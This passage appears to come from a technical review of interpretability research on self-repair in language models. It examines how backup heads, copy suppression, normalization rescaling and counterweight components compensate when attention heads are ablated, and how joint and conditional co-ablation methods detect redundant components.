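In 2026, researchers separated the parts of self-repair more precisely, though on narrower tasks. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* returns to the task of choosing "Mary" over "John" and ablates the heads that retrieve the correct name. In GPT-2 XL, a larger GPT-2, ablating the ten strongest of these heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. The last row of this table is calculated by subtraction.

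| Source of repair in GPT-2 XL | Logits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Other heads and MLP layers (net change) | 0.51 | 53% |
| Copy-suppression heads suppressing less | 0.32 | 33% |
| Final normalization | 0.14 | 14% |

The 53% covers every component outside the ablated and copy-suppression heads, so it includes both backup activity and the effect of any MLP neurons that stopped erasing.

Normalization never contributed more than 0.21 logits in this model, and its contribution became slightly negative once the researchers ablated more than about 140 heads. Ahmad and colleagues found an even smaller role for it. They changed individual neurons in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, while the models judged statements true or false. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the later response they checked.

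These results and the 30% from Rushing and Nanda come from different measurements, so they may not conflict. Rescaling multiplies whatever remains, so it has a larger effect on a larger quantity. The logit of a correct token can be 10 or more above those of other tokens, while the margin between "Mary" and "John" is typically around 4. A 2% rescaling adds 0.2 to a gap of 10 and 0.08 to a margin of 4. Ahmad and colleagues also mostly replaced a neuron's value with its value on a statement with the opposite answer, which may not shorten the residual vector at all.

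Rescaling can also make unrelated components look like backups, because it amplifies everything that remains after an ablation. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* froze the normalization in GPT-2 small, the known backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in importance they show when the name-movers are removed, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. The backups' response was therefore mostly real, but rescaling had inflated the apparent response of the other heads.

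A harder question is whether larger models repair themselves more or less. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* compares six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each, the researchers ablated enough retrieval heads to remove a direct contribution of roughly 0.8 logits. For the last column, they also held the main responding heads at their normal outputs. The shares are calculated from the other figures.

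| Model size (parameters) | Direct loss | Actual fall in margin | Share repaired | Fall with responding heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 1.02 |

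The three smallest models ended with a slightly larger margin than before the ablation. The two largest restored only about a third of the lost margin, partly because larger models have less suppression to release. In the intact 410-million-parameter model, copy-suppression heads reduce the margin by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter model.

Large models still have components that compensate for an ablation. At 12 billion parameters, holding just the selected backup heads at their normal outputs increased the damage by about 0.30 logits, even though the net response of all the eligible attention heads was only 0.07 logits. Some heads may reduce the damage while others add to it, so that the changes nearly cancel, but the researchers did not test this.

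This evidence is too limited to show that self-repair fades in large models. It covers one task with templated prompts, and the largest model had 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. McGrath and colleagues found about 70% restoration in a 7-billion-parameter model, more than double the share in the Pythia model of nearly the same size, so size alone doesn't determine how much a model repairs. They ablated whole layers, used factual prompts and measured a single token's logit, and any of these choices could affect the result.

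In all of these experiments, an ablation can put the network into a state that no real input would produce, and Rushing and Nanda warn that some apparent repair may be a side effect of this. Two newer results suggest that this doesn't explain all of the repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* reports repair after milder damage, in which the researchers rounded the heads' weights coarsely but left the heads running. In the smallest Pythia model, ten rounded heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the margin fell by only 0.54.

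*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares ablations of blocks in an image-recognition model with artificial disturbances of the same size that are unrelated to what the block computed. Compensation depended on the content that the ablation removed, which a general response to disturbance would not explain.

### What the averages hide

Researchers can often find circuits despite partial repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that a researcher usually only has to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they tend to stand out even after repair has masked much of their effect. Borderline components are more likely to be misclassified.

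Average repair is nearly useless for a certificate, which has to hold on every input in its set. Proving that an ablation removes a behaviour requires an upper limit on repair, while proving that a model can tolerate losing a component requires a lower limit. An average of 70% provides neither, because repair on a particular input can be above 100% or below zero.

The processing that makes the averages readable also discards the cases that matter most for a proof. Clipping removes the extreme values, and keeping only the top 2% of tokens leaves out the rest, where a head with a small direct effect can still change the length of the residual vector. The relationship at layer 23 of the Chinchilla model is very regular, but that regularity does not determine the largest deviation from the line.

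Rescaling is the easier of the two mechanisms to bound. When only the normalization comes after a head, ablating that head can shorten the vector by at most the length of the resulting change. On every input where that change is at most 5% of the vector's length, S/S′ can't exceed 1/0.95, or about 1.053, so rescaling adds at most 5.3% to whatever positive logit remains. The calculation is harder for heads in earlier layers because later components also change the vector.

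A proof has no comparable shortcut for anti-erasure. The neurons that contribute most to the repair vary from prompt to prompt, so a proof can't check only a fixed list of them. It would have to cover all the neurons in the later MLP layers, including those whose small changes usually cancel, because on some input those changes might all point in the same direction.

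## Whether compensation is a backup function or a release of existing opposition

Later layers of a language model can make up for the loss of an attention head, which is strange because nobody switches off heads in normal use. McGrath and colleagues remark that this ability looks like a waste of parameters. One explanation is that some components are backups, which take over when the primary components fail. Another is that the model compensates without any component taking over. Some later components may already have been lowering the answer's score in response to the primary components, so they lower it less after an ablation. A standard ablation can't separate these explanations, because it only compares the model before and after.

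### Four things that look alike under ablation

Suppose head A adds 2.0 to the margin between "Mary" and "John", and the model still prefers "Mary" after a researcher removes A. The researcher suspects that a later head, B, is responsible. This table gives made-up values for B's contribution to the margin under four explanations. The rest of the model adds 0.5 throughout.

| What B is | A intact | A at half strength | A ablated |
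|---|---|---|---|
| A second path that is always active | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A dormant path that switches on | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| A component that opposes A | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| An artefact of the ablation | 0 | 0 | 1.0 with some substitute values, 0 with others |

If B is always active, removing A lowers the margin by the full 2.0, so the usual formula gives zero self-repair. But the model still outputs "Mary", and a researcher who counts correct answers instead of measuring margins could easily mistake this for recovery.

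To recognise a dormant path, the researcher has to weaken component A in steps. Component B would contribute nothing at first and then start contributing. An opposing component is easier to spot because its contribution is negative in the intact model and moves toward zero as A gets weaker.

The researcher can check for an artefact by repeating the ablation with several substitute values, preferably ones that A takes on real inputs. Some of the amplification by the final normalization is such an artefact, since zero ablation tends to cause more of it than resample ablation.

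Real components often don't fit a single category. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small already raise the margin in the intact model and matter more as the name-movers weaken, so they are partly an always-active path and partly a responsive one.

Researchers can measure opposition in the intact model, which lets them limit how much repair its release could explain. In GPT-2 XL, the copy-suppression heads that *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* identifies lower the margin by 0.41 logits. Releasing that suppression completely would therefore restore only 0.41 logits, but the total repair after ablating ten retrieval heads was 0.97. More than half of the repair must have come from other sources, possibly including opposing neurons that nobody has identified.

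The mix also differs between models. For an ablation that removes 0.5 logits of direct contribution, weaker copy suppression made up for about 73% of the loss in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model but only about 10% in the 12-billion-parameter one. Whether compensation is a backup function or a release of existing opposition may therefore depend on the model, even within one family.

### Dropout, natural dropout and correction during training

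Wang and colleagues suggest that dropout may explain the backup components, since a network that keeps losing random parts during training would benefit from having spares. McGrath and colleagues regard this explanation as disproved, because their model compensates even though it was trained without dropout or the related methods that skip whole layers. But their result doesn't rule out that dropout played a part in GPT-2 small. Testing that would require two otherwise identical models, one trained with dropout and one without.

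McGrath and colleagues suggest another explanation for backup components, which they call "natural dropout". Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, might occasionally break a component. A network that could tolerate the breakage would then do better in training, even if that tolerance were useless afterwards. They stress that this is a conjecture. Testing it would mean searching a model's training history for components that broke and checking whether backups developed in response.

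The training histories examined so far suggest a more mundane origin for at least the suppressing heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* reports that in the four smaller of six Pythia models, the margin for the correct name rises in the middle layers above its final value and then falls, which the paper calls an overshoot. At several stages of training in four of the models, suppression broadly followed the size of the overshoot. The two grew together in some periods, levelled off or declined in others, and in some cases both stayed weak.

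We would expect this if suppression develops to tone down predictions that are too strong on ordinary text, with self-repair as a by-product. However, the two quantities were only observed changing together, and neither was manipulated, so something else could be driving both.

There is also evidence that a model can tolerate kinds of damage that were absent from its training. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers with attention but no MLP layers on clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They then corrupted some of the numbers and had the models predict the next one. The larger model still got half of the answers right with 40% of the positions corrupted. Switching off all eight heads in a single layer also made little difference to accuracy on average.

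Garg and Beck treat recovery from bad inputs as related to self-repair but distinct from it, so their experiment is indirect evidence. It suggests that a model doesn't need training on corrupted text to cope with it. But gradient descent could have broken components in these small models too, so the experiment doesn't count against natural dropout.

### Layers that correct a running estimate

Rushing and Nanda discuss iterative inference, an explanation of self-repair that doesn't require any damage during training. In this account, the residual stream holds an estimate of the final answer, and each layer reduces the error in that estimate.

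Suppose an early component writes a signal that a name has to be copied, and several later heads can copy names. The first of these heads to read the signal copies "Mary" and may also write a signal that the name has been copied. If a researcher ablates that head, the original signal is still in the residual stream, and a later head copies the name instead. In this account, no head is a dedicated backup, and the name-movers copy the name because they come first.

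Rushing and Nanda offer some evidence for this. They took the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium, multiplied it by three and added it to the stream that the head reads. The head then contributed less to the correct answer, in proportion to the amount added, so its output seems to contain something like the "done" signal. But other heads contributed more when they read their own output, and some showed a mixture of both effects.

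They also found that GPT-2 small's backup heads copy names on ordinary text, with nothing ablated. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the name-movers normally read, the backups copied the name. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Rushing and Nanda note, the test is equivalent to zero-ablating every component in between, which is a bigger disturbance than most of the ablations it is supposed to explain.

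Some evidence also counts against the iterative inference hypothesis. Previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to undergo repair, although Rushing and Nanda describe this as anecdotal. Some circuits also depend on a fixed sequence of steps, as when S-inhibition heads steer the name-movers away from "John". It's hard to see how layers that each improve a guess on their own would produce such a sequence. Iterative inference therefore describes at most some of a model's heads.

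*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that layers correct each other. The paper compares what different layers add to the residual stream using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. If layers only built on each other's outputs, the similarities should be zero or positive.

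Across about 100,000 tokens of text, the outputs of adjacent layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. If two layers' outputs are equally long, −0.2 means that the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first wrote. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. Patrawala and colleagues found the pattern in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), mostly in the first two-thirds of the layers.

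A similarity of −0.2 is large for vectors with 4,096 entries, because two random ones would almost never reach even −0.1, which is six standard deviations from zero. Some directions are also more common than others within a layer, and allowing for this reduces a typical case to about three standard deviations. The pattern comes from training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through, had begun to appear by 21%, and then strengthened.

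Two layers could write opposing vectors because both respond to an earlier signal. To test this, Patrawala and colleagues changed how much of one layer's output the next layer could read, from none to double the usual amount. The second layer's opposition increased roughly in proportion to the amount it could read. When it could read none of the output, it wrote partly in the same direction as the missing output, most strongly in the early layers. That resembles self-repair, although the researchers caution that such extreme settings put the model in a state it never reaches in normal use.

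The correction is also selective. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how the second layer responds to a small change in each direction. Among the directions in which the first layer had written most, the second layer cancelled one group almost completely and amplified another by about half. They propose, but haven't tested, that a layer writes several candidate interpretations and the next layer removes the wrong ones. At "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only the right one.

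None of this can explain the backup name-movers, because the pattern is absent in GPT-2. It is also absent in Microsoft's Phi models. Patrawala and colleagues suggest dropout may be the reason, since both families use it. If they are right, dropout discourages one kind of compensation, nearly the reverse of what Wang and colleagues proposed. The evidence for this is weak, because the two families differ from the other five in many other ways.

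### Ablations as doses of a signal

Ahmad and colleagues make the strongest case against the backup interpretation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026). They argue that later components respond to a primary component at a fixed rate, with or without an ablation. To measure that rate, they needed to control how much of the primary component's signal an ablation removes.

The study's four models classified factual statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" (an invented pair). In each model, one or two neurons accounted for much of the classification. Setting these neurons to the values they take on the partner statement reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 53 to 57%.

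They then set the primary neurons to a range of values, on a scale they call the dose, λ:

neuron's value = m + λ × (a − a′)/2

Here a is the neuron's normal value on the statement, a′ is its value on the partner, and m is the average of the two. At λ = 1 the neuron is unchanged, at λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at λ = −1 its value is a′, so it signals the wrong answer.

Suppose a neuron's value is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so m is 4. Zero ablation sets the neuron to 0, which requires λ = −2. This reverses the neuron's signal at twice the normal strength, rather than just removing it. If the two values were 4.2 and 3.8 instead, zero ablation would require λ = −20.

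Mean ablation with a balanced reference set gives an average dose of 0, but in these models it gave doses as strong as 5.1 on individual pairs. In resample ablation, the substitute is about equally likely to come from another true statement, which changes little, or from a false one, which reverses the signal.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component contributed to the right answer. They replaced the component's value with its value on the partner statement, keeping the primary neurons dosed in both cases, and recorded how far the margin fell. Within the range of values the primary neurons naturally take, from λ = 1 to λ = −1, the results approximately followed a straight line:

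contribution = own + γλ

"Own" is the part of the component's contribution that doesn't depend on the primary neurons, and γ is the rate at which the contribution changes with their signal. Ahmad and colleagues call the component a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it contributes less when the signal is stronger, and a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes the signal on.

For one neuron in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, own is about −1.79 and γ about −1.16. The formula gives these contributions:

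| Dose | Primary neurons | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unchanged | −2.95 |
| 0 | no true/false signal | −1.79 |
| −1 | signal reversed | −0.63 |

Removing the signal raises this neuron's contribution by 1.16. This increase would count as compensation in a before-and-after comparison, but the neuron opposes the right answer at all three doses.

The researchers tested 81 later components whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". For 68 of them, γ was clearly different from zero, and of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers fitted each line using only the three doses in the table, then used it to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of a component's range. A component that stayed idle until the signal fell below some level would have produced a flat stretch followed by a rise, so the accuracy of the straight-line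 predictions is good evidence that most of these components aren't switches.

The size of γ was also partly predictable from the weights. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the vector a primary neuron writes aligns with what each later component reads. Components with closer alignment tended to respond more strongly, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. This supports the claim that the response is a property of the trained network and isn't created by the ablation. But alignment correlated about as well with the components' ordinary contributions, so the relationship isn't specific to the response.

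The experiment was repeated on the "Mary" task in GPT-2 small, with name-mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 dosed. Of the ten later heads in the circuit that could respond, seven followed the law, all as counterweights. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had the largest γ in magnitude at −0.89, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.13.

### What the dose account leaves unexplained

The evidence supports a smooth response more strongly than a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues report that curves with one extra term predicted the held-out doses much better, although the slopes hardly changed. The line also fits poorly at strong doses, because most components' responses flattened out once the primary signal was more than fully reversed. Zero ablation can easily produce doses that strong.

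A more basic difficulty is that the word "counterweight" covers both components that lower the right answer's score in the intact model and components that only raise it less when the primary signal is present. Ahmad and colleagues define a counterweight by its slope, γ, so both kinds qualify. For example, one attention component in Mistral-7B has an own value of 0.30 and a γ of −0.08, so it contributes about 0.22 normally and 0.30 when the primary signal is gone. It meets their definition, but it never opposes the right answer within the natural range and behaves like a weak backup.

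The claim that GPT-2 small's backups only release an opposition has the same problem. As a group, they raise the margin in the intact model, so most of what they do there isn't opposition. A negative slope shows that the name-movers' signal suppresses a head. McDougall and colleagues had already found this suppression in the weights, and it is compatible with calling these heads backups.

The slopes of the six backups that come after the dosed name-movers are also small, adding up to only about 0.26, whereas the contribution of all eight backups grew by 1.11 in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured contributions differently, and because Ahmad and colleagues dosed two name-movers while *Conditional Co-Ablation* ablated three. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the dose experiment misses part of the response.

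Head 10.6 is an example. Its contribution tripled in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, but its slope in the dose experiment was too close to zero to count. (With a second way of setting the reference, Ahmad and colleagues report that all ten later heads respond.)

One possible reason is that a dose changes only what differs between the two prompts. If the name-movers also write something that is the same for both, such as the "done" signal of iterative inference, no dose changes it. A backup that responds to the absence of that signal would then react to zero ablation, which removes everything the name-movers write, but not to any dose. This explanation would fit the finding that most of the backups hardly changed when McDougall and colleagues removed only the direction that raises the score of "Mary", but nobody has tested it directly.

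The dose account explains a good deal of what researchers have called self-repair, but Ahmad and colleagues concede that their results do not rule out dormant backups, which are components that barely respond in the intact model and become active only under ablation. They studied only one answer position in one true-or-false task, apart from the GPT-2 test, and they picked components whose weights relate to recognisable words.

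### Ordinary inputs and tampering

For a guarantee, it matters whether compensation happens only when someone alters the network or also during normal use. A compensating path that is always active contributes on ordinary inputs, so researchers can in principle find it by analyzing the intact model.

Opposition also operates on ordinary inputs, where a counterweight subtracts less when the prompt produces a weaker signal in the primary components. A certificate about the intact model must therefore cover counterweights across the whole range of signals that its inputs can produce. Under iterative inference, a later head would similarly compensate whenever an earlier one fell short. Garg and Beck may have observed such compensation in an unaltered model given misspelled and incomplete prompts, but they did not check whether counterweights or backup heads were involved.

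A component can contribute little on one kind of text and much more on another. GPT-2 small's backup heads contribute little on sentences about Mary and John going to the store, but Rushing and Nanda observed them copying names in other text. A proof that a head contributes almost nothing could therefore be correct for every such sentence but false for a news article.

A true switch, like the one in McGrath and colleagues' toy network, might contribute nothing on any input until a primary component fails. If natural dropout favours spare components that are otherwise idle, we would expect it to produce such switches.

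Artefacts also appear only after tampering, and only with certain substitute values. They still matter if the tampering is permanent. If a developer releases a model with a head set to zero, users get the amplified logits.

Which explanation is right matters less for claims about a model after an ablation. In the made-up table, ablating A raises B's contribution by 1.0 whether B is dormant (from 0 to 1.0) or opposes A (from −1.0 to 0). A proof that removing A removes the behaviour has to account for that increase in both cases.

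## Why single ablations miss backups and what joint ablations find

Suppose a network outputs the maximum of two components, A and B, which each have a value of 2. Ablating either one alone leaves the output at 2 because the other is still intact. Testing the components one at a time would suggest that neither matters, but ablating both reduces the output to 0.

The interaction term measures the damage that single ablations fail to predict:

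interaction(A, B) = cost of ablating both − cost of ablating A − cost of ablating B

Here the interaction is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2. If the network added the two values instead, the output would be 4, each single ablation would lower the output by 2, ablating both would lower it by 4, and the interaction would be 0. A positive interaction means that each component matters more once the other is ablated.

Testing every pair can still miss backups. If a third component, C, also has a value of 2, ablating any two of the three leaves the output unchanged, and only ablating all three brings it to 0. When several components can each produce a behaviour on their own, the behaviour persists unless all of them are ablated.

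### AND, OR and ADDER relations

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies the connections into a component by how its inputs combine. In an OR gate, any one input is enough to produce the effect, as in the network that outputs the larger value. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes separately. This table gives a numerical example of each gate, with two inputs of 2.

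| Relation | Output with both | Cost of removing one | Cost of removing both | Interaction | Gain from restoring one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR (larger value) | 2 | 0 | 2 | +2 | 2 |
| AND (smaller value) | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| ADDER (sum) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The last column needs a denoising test. Researchers run the model on an altered version of the prompt, such as a sentence with three different names, and paste in one component's output from the normal prompt. A resample ablation is called a noising test when it runs the model on the normal prompt and takes the substitute output from the altered one.

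Noising tests of single components miss OR gates, because removing either input alone doesn't change the output. Denoising tests miss AND gates, because restoring either input alone doesn't restore the output. Both kinds of test find ADDER gates. Chen and colleagues prove this for gates that feed directly into the output. They also note that most methods for finding circuits use noising, so the connections these methods miss are the redundant ones.

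Some methods test connections one at a time and permanently remove each one that can be removed without harming the output. In an OR gate with two inputs, such a method removes the first input it tests because the second still produces the output. It then keeps the second because removing both would destroy the output. The resulting circuit is faithful but contains only one of the gate's two inputs, and the search order determines which one.

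Chen and colleagues propose running both the noising and denoising tests. They label a connection OR if only denoising finds it, AND if only noising finds it, and ADDER if both do. To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component of GPT-2 small during the "Mary" task. Removing one OR connection changed the output very little. This partly follows from the definition, since a connection gets the OR label only if the noising test missed it. A more informative result is that OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, as we would expect if they are redundant paths, while AND gates usually joined components with different functions.

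The labels also depend on how many connections each test keeps. If noising keeps far more than denoising, some ADDER connections are mislabeled as AND, so the researchers kept roughly equal numbers of connections in the two tests.

Even both tests together would miss a fully dormant backup. Both inputs to an OR gate are active on the normal prompt, so pasting either of them into the altered run restores the output. But in the toy network of McGrath and colleagues, the backup outputs 0 in every run without an intervention, so neither removing it nor pasting in its output has any effect.

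### Interaction effects in patching scores

Noising and denoising are both forms of activation patching, the standard way to measure how much a component matters. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two scores differ by an interaction term:

noising score = denoising score + interaction

The noising score is the drop in the margin when a researcher replaces one component's output in a normal run. The denoising score is the rise when they restore only that component in an altered run. The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network.

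For component A in the OR gate, the noising score is 0 and the denoising score is 2, so the interaction is −2. Redundancy makes this interaction negative, but it makes the interaction between two jointly ablated components positive.

In GPT-2 small, name-mover head 9.9 had the highest denoising score of any head, 2.58, across 1,000 pairs of prompts. It ranked only twelfth by noising, with a score of 0.29, because an interaction of −2.28 cancelled most of its effect. The four backup heads that act like weak name-movers in the intact model ranked between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising.

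Switching to denoising would miss different heads. Nine heads early in the circuit help detect that "John" appears twice. All nine rank among the top 26 heads under noising, but only one does under denoising. The altered prompts contain no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads alone passes little useful information to the later heads.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the interaction:

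|interaction| ≤ ‖change in the component‖ × ‖change in what bypasses it‖ × curvature

One change is how far the altered prompt moves the component's output, and the other is how far it moves the signals that bypass the component. The curvature measures how far the later layers depart from a linear response. If the altered prompt barely changes the network's internal values, the interaction tends to be small. When the altered prompts only swapped the names, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.92. When the altered prompts used three different names, the correlation fell to 0.51. Agreement between the two scores is therefore weak evidence that a network has no redundancy, because a researcher can produce that agreement by choosing altered prompts similar to the originals.

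Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from hand-written programs, because they know the correct circuit in advance. In 99 of 129 such networks, the interactions were practically zero for every component, so a method could do well on these networks without being able to find a backup.

A component's interaction score combines its interactions with the rest of the network, so it doesn't show which other components are involved. To find out, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name-movers and measured the documented backups' noising scores again. The eight backups responded differently, which an average over them conceals. Three of them (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) mattered about as much as before. Head 9.0 couldn't have responded, because it is in the same layer as two of the name-movers and before the third, so it never reads their outputs. But the score of head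 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

Large interactions can also have causes other than backups. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the margin by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the margin by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and lowered it by 1.08 when the circuit was ablated.

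### The cost of testing sets

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained ten small transformers to sort lists of numbers and tested them on lists longer than those in training. In each model, Ye identified components that could be removed with little harm even though their weights had large gradients, which researchers often take as a sign of importance. Ablating one of these components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8 points.

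The paper describes this as 14 times the damage predicted from the single ablations, but it gets 14 by dividing the joint drop by the average single drop, when it should divide by the sum of the single drops. The paper doesn't give the number of components in each joint ablation. If Ye ablated every attention head that fits the description, about 3.5 per model, the single drops would add up to around 11 points and the joint drop would be four times that.

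The gap between single and joint ablations is still large, but it varies a lot between models. In one model, single ablations lowered accuracy by 9 points on average and the joint ablation lowered it by 14, which is less than two average single drops combined. In another, single ablations did not lower accuracy on average, but the joint ablation removed all 73 points of it.

Measuring only accuracy can also make components look redundant when they aren't. Suppose the margin for the right answer is 3, and two components each add 2 to it. Removing one leaves a margin of 1, so the answer is still right, but removing both leaves −1, so the answer is wrong. This looks like an OR gate in terms of accuracy, but the margin shows that it is an ADDER. Ye measured the damage only in accuracy, so this may explain some of the gap.

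Each of these models has only 20 components, so a researcher could test all of the roughly one million possible sets. Larger models have far too many sets to test them all. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports how long it takes to ablate every head in turn, using one GPU and 48 prompts. The other times in this table assume that joint ablations run at the same speed.

| Sets tested | GPT-2 small (144 heads) | Time | Llama 3.1 8B (1,024 heads) | Time |
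|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single heads | 144 | 3 seconds | 1,024 | 3 minutes |
| Pairs | 10,296 | 3.5 minutes | 523,776 | 26 hours |
| Triples | 487,344 | 2.7 hours | 178 million | 1 year |

Testing every pair and triple of heads in GPT-2 small is practical. But its name-movers and documented backups total eleven heads, and testing every set of eleven would take around six million years, because there are about nine quadrillion of them.

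### Conditional co-ablation

*Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids most of this computation by starting from a set of primary components that the researcher supplies and looking only for other components that matter more once that set is ablated. The figures here are from the latest version of the paper, as earlier versions give different results.

The method scores each candidate head in four steps:

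1. Ablate the candidate alone and record how much every token's logit changes.
2. Restore the candidate, ablate the whole primary set and record the new logits.
3. Ablate the candidate as well and record how much the logits change from step 2.
4. Reduce the changes from steps 1 and 3 to a single size each, and subtract the first size from the second.

The size of a change is a variance, averaged over the prompts:

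size = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

Here vᵢ is the change in token i's logit, pᵢ is the probability the intact model gives that token, and v̄ is the average change, weighted by those probabilities. Changes to likely tokens count for more, and a change that shifts every logit equally has a size of zero.

Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 90%. Ablating a dormant backup changes nothing while the name-movers are on. Once they are off, ablating the backup lowers the logit of "Mary" by 2 and leaves the other logits unchanged. The size of that change is 0.9 × 0.1 × 2² = 0.36, so the backup's score is 0.36 − 0 = 0.36. An irrelevant head scores 0 − 0 = 0. A head whose ablation lowers the logit of "Mary" by 2 in both cases also scores 0.36 − 0.36 = 0, because it matters equally whether the name-movers are on or off.

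Scoring 141 candidates takes 284 runs through the prompts, or about six seconds on GPT-2 small. The researcher doesn't have to specify the right answer, but squaring the changes discards their direction, so a high score can come from a head that helps the right answer or one that hurts it.

### What single-component scores cannot detect

The paper proves that some backups are undetectable by scores that measure one component at a time in the intact model. The proof constructs a network with a dormant backup, b, and an irrelevant component, n:

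logits = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

The vector w is what the behaviour adds to the logits. The primary components set q to 1 when they are working, and q is 0 when they are off. Both b and n are normally 1.

While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of b, so ablating b or changing it by a small amount has no effect on the output. The same is true of n, which doesn't appear in the formula. Measuring each component's value, the effect of a small change to it and the effect of ablating it gives 1, 0 and 0 for both, so any score based only on these three measurements must rate b and n equally. When q is 0, the bracket equals b, so ablating b removes the behaviour, while ablating n still has no effect.

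This shows that such a network can exist, but not that trained models contain perfectly dormant backups. The result also applies only to scores that use those three measurements. A researcher who inspected the weights could see that b has a path to the output and n does not.

A second proof shows what the method measures when there are several primary components. A candidate can interact with each primary, with each pair, and so on up to the whole set. With three name-movers, there are seven interactions: three with single name-movers, three with pairs and one with all three. Removing all the primaries changes the candidate's effect by exactly the sum of these interactions, so the researcher doesn't need to measure them separately.

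The opening example with three components works the same way. If A and B are the primaries, the drop in performance from ablating C is 0 while A and B are intact and 2 once both are removed. C's interaction is 0 with A alone, 0 with B alone, and 2 with both together.

But the sum can hide interactions that cancel each other out. If the researcher supplies only A as the primary set, B still runs, so ablating C does not reduce performance and C looks irrelevant.

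### Recovering GPT-2 small's backups

To test the method, the researchers gave it GPT-2 small's three name-movers and ranked the other 141 heads. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect one has 1.

| Ranking | Measured on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
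| Single ablation | Intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score | Intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect size alone | Model without name-movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |

Comparing the model with and without the name-movers matters more than the choice of score. Subtracting the best gradient-based score's value in the intact model from its value without the name-movers raised the AUC to 0.938.

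Only eight of the 141 heads are documented backups, so a ranking with an AUC of 0.941 still has many errors near the top. The method's top eight heads include four of the documented backups, and its top twenty include six.

The documented list also favours any method that ablates the name-movers, because Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their direct effects after that same ablation. As a check, the researchers tested both methods on the five likely backups they had identified from the intact model alone. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 and single ablation scored 0.444.

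A simpler ranking does almost as well, with an AUC of 0.93, and requires no ablation. It ranks heads by co-activation, which is how closely their outputs grow and shrink with those of the name-movers from prompt to prompt. Researchers can therefore find real backups in the intact model. This doesn't contradict the proof, because co-activation compares components with one another.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* argues that co-activation picks a set of heads with the wrong role. The researchers removed the name-movers along with each method's top eight heads, then compared the margins with those after removing the name-movers and the documented backups. The average difference was 0.99 for conditional co-ablation and 1.79 for co-activation. But eight random heads gave 1.24, so conditional co-ablation's match isn't close either.

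A control with the wrong primary sets gives the strongest evidence that the method isn't just picking heads that become important after any disturbance of similar size. The researchers tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in damage to the margin, size of the change in the output, and depth in the network. With these sets as the primaries, the average AUC for finding the documented backups was 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

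The selected heads also help with the repair. With the name-movers ablated, holding the method's top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model lowered the margin by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads. But holding the eight heads chosen by the best gradient-based score lowered it by 1.36, and none of those is a documented backup. A large fall is therefore evidence that a set of heads takes part in the response, but it doesn't show that they are backups, meaning heads that copy "Mary" when the name-movers can't.

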